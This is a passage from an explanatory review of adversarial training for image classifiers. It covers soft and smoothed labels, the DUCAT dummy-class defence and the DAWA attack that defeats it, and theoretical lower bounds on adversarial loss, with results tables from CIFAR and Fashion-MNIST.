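The teacher's label for the clean picture shows which classes look alike, but it can't reflect what the perturbation has removed. That requires a label computed from the attacked picture, which is worth copying only if the teacher is robust enough on such pictures. Zhu and colleagues doubted that the teacher is always robust enough, and let the student rely partly on its own predictions.

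Other methods don't use a separate teacher. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training picture and penalises departures from it. If the network has predicted 80% cat for a picture over many passes, the penalty discourages a late jump to 100%. Wei and colleagues expect temporal ensembling to preserve shared features too. Self-guided label refinement (SGLR) softens the one-hot labels themselves, using predictions from the network and from an averaged copy of it.

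Adversarially trained networks are much less robust on some classes than on others, so Zhao and colleagues varied the softness of the labels by class. They gave the hard classes sharper labels, with a smoothing weight of 0.05, and the easy classes softer labels, with a weight of 0.35. The comparison network used 0.2 for every class. Their full method uses a teacher and adjusts the temperature of its predictions for each class according to the student's current errors.

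| Change | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the best pass, labels unchanged (Wei and colleagues) | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Learned soft labels, 2021 result cited by Wei and colleagues | 41 | 48 |
| SGLR instead of MART, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 test | 53.02 | 55.06 |
| Class-dependent instead of uniform smoothing (Zhao and colleagues) | 52.12 | 52.36 |

The rows come from different networks and attacks, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The seven-point gain from learned soft labels is large compared with the others, but it is not all due to the labels. The 2021 method, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, also averaged the network's weights over training. Its starting point of 41% is also close to what Wei and colleagues measured at the end of ordinary adversarial training, and in their run stopping early alone recovered over five points.

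*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the SGLR figures. MART is adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified pictures. In the same test, SGLR scores 50.81% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which is lower than its score under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should be the harder attack, so something in the test weakened it, and the two-point gain is only suggestive.

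Class-dependent smoothing mainly shifts robustness from some classes to others. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD attack on the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average over all ten classes rose by only 0.24 points, so the other eight must have lost an average of about 1.5 points each. That trade may be worthwhile when an attacker can choose the weakest class. Smoothing can cause PGD to overestimate robustness, although this is less likely here because the networks were adversarially trained.

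This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that labels should reflect uncertainty. Images from the hard classes are presumably the most ambiguous after an attack, so accurate labels for them would be softer, yet sharper labels helped. Sharper labels also produce larger weight updates, which seem to have mattered more for these classes than the accuracy of the labels.

### Dummy classes

In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed DUCAT, a defence that adds a dummy class for each real class. For $K$ real classes the network has $2K$ outputs, and the dummy for class $y$ is at position $y+K$. Training teaches the network to classify clean pictures of cats as "cat" and attacked ones as "dummy cat". At test time, the classifier reports "cat" for either output. The network no longer has to give a picture and its attacked version the same output, which should ease the conflict between clean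 and robust accuracy.

Suppose an attacked cat has logits of 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog, 4 for dummy cat and 1 for dummy dog. The classifier still labels it "cat", because dummy cat counts as cat. But the usual logit difference, which compares cat with its strongest rival, is $4 - 2 = +2$, so the attack appears to have succeeded. Targeting dog does not fully solve the problem, because the usual targeted loss compares only dog with cat and leaves out the 4 on dummy cat.

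Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, start from the condition for a real error:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0 .$$

Their attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class and of its dummy at the same time, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(z_y - z_{y+K})}} .$$

With $k = 1$, the example gives $\alpha = 0.12$, so the attack focuses mostly on lowering the dummy cat logit. As that logit falls, the weight shifts back to the cat logit. This gradual shift worked better than a hard switch between the two. The attack also divides the logits by the gap between the top two to protect its gradients from underflow.

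| Training at 8/255 | No attack (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | DAWA, 100 steps (%) | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training with dummies | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART with dummies | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training with dummies | 70.71 | 29.56 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |

On the first network, DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The networks here are ResNet-18s, and Hu and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18, which has no dummy classes, kept 41.88% accuracy under AutoAttack. The dummy classes therefore seem to have raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, the usual trade-off. This is the clearest recent case of a defence that looks strong under the full AutoAttack but fails against an attack designed for that defence, even though the network was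 adversarially trained.

### The loss no classifier can avoid

Some errors under attack may be unavoidable. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the smallest cross-entropy that any classifier could have on a given set of pictures from two classes. Like Dai and colleagues' lowest possible error, the figure depends on conflicts, meaning pairs of pictures from different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. Let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the true class of picture $v$ anywhere within the budget. If $u$ and $v$ conflict, there is an image where the two probabilities have to share a total of 1, so the problem becomes

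$$\min_q \; -\sum_v P_v \log q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_u + q_v \leq 1 \text{ for every conflicting pair},$$

where $P_v$ is the share of the data that picture $v$ represents and every $q_v$ lies between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, and the team's algorithm solves it in tens of seconds for thousands of pictures.

Suppose one horse conflicts with two cats, and all three pictures count equally. The best choice assigns the correct class a probability of 1/3 for the horse and 2/3 for each cat, for an average loss of 0.64. No classifier can reach a one-hot target for the horse, but the ideal soft label is awkward too, because it assigns the horse a 2/3 probability of being a cat. When Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks on such ideal labels, they first raised the true class's probability to a minimum value to avoid adding label noise.

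They tested this on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, with large L2 budgets. Always answering 50–50 would give a loss of 0.693.

| Labels in adversarial training | Budget 4.6, training loss | Budget 4.6, test loss | Budget 5.0, training loss | Budget 5.0, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Ideal soft labels, clipped | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | – | 0.401 | – |

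The soft labels closed about half of the gap to the lowest possible training loss at the smaller budget and nearly two thirds at the larger one. A bigger network helped about as much as the soft labels. With one-hot labels and a budget of 5.0, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-101 lowered the loss from 0.45 to 0.42, whereas trying 15 activation functions made no significant difference. TRADES did worse than one-hot adversarial training at these budgets. The gap to the lowest possible value was far larger on CIFAR-10, and on every dataset it was larger for the error rate than for cross-entropy.

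With more than two classes, checking only pairs of pictures can give a bound on the loss that is too low. If the attacker can turn a cat, a dog and a horse into the same image, the pairwise rule allows each of them a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. But the three probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves 1/3 each and a loss of 1.10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the exact bound by applying this constraint to every group of pictures that the attacker can turn into the same image. It also describes the best classifier. Where pictures of several classes can be turned into the same image, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy gives each of those classes some probability, while the one that minimises the error rate may give some of them none.

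The cross-entropy bound agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 training pictures do not conflict at the usual budgets. For CIFAR-10 cats and horses, the lowest possible loss on 5,000 training pictures per class stays at zero up to an L2 budget of about 4, which is eight times the standard 0.5 and more than twice the L2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation. Conflicts between training pictures therefore cannot explain the trouble one-hot labels cause at 8/255. If labels for attacked pictures should be less certain at that budget, the reason is that a classifier has to judge pictures it has never seen, and similar-looking ones may belong to another class.

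A bound computed from a sample can also be too optimistic. In tests on artificial data with a known distribution, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the sample bound fell further below the true bound as the number of dimensions grew. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions.

The human study is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible. The leading CIFAR-10 network classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, while people get about 90% right. Invalid images may explain why people fall about 10 points short of 100%, but the gap of about 15 points between the network and people comes from errors that people mostly avoid.
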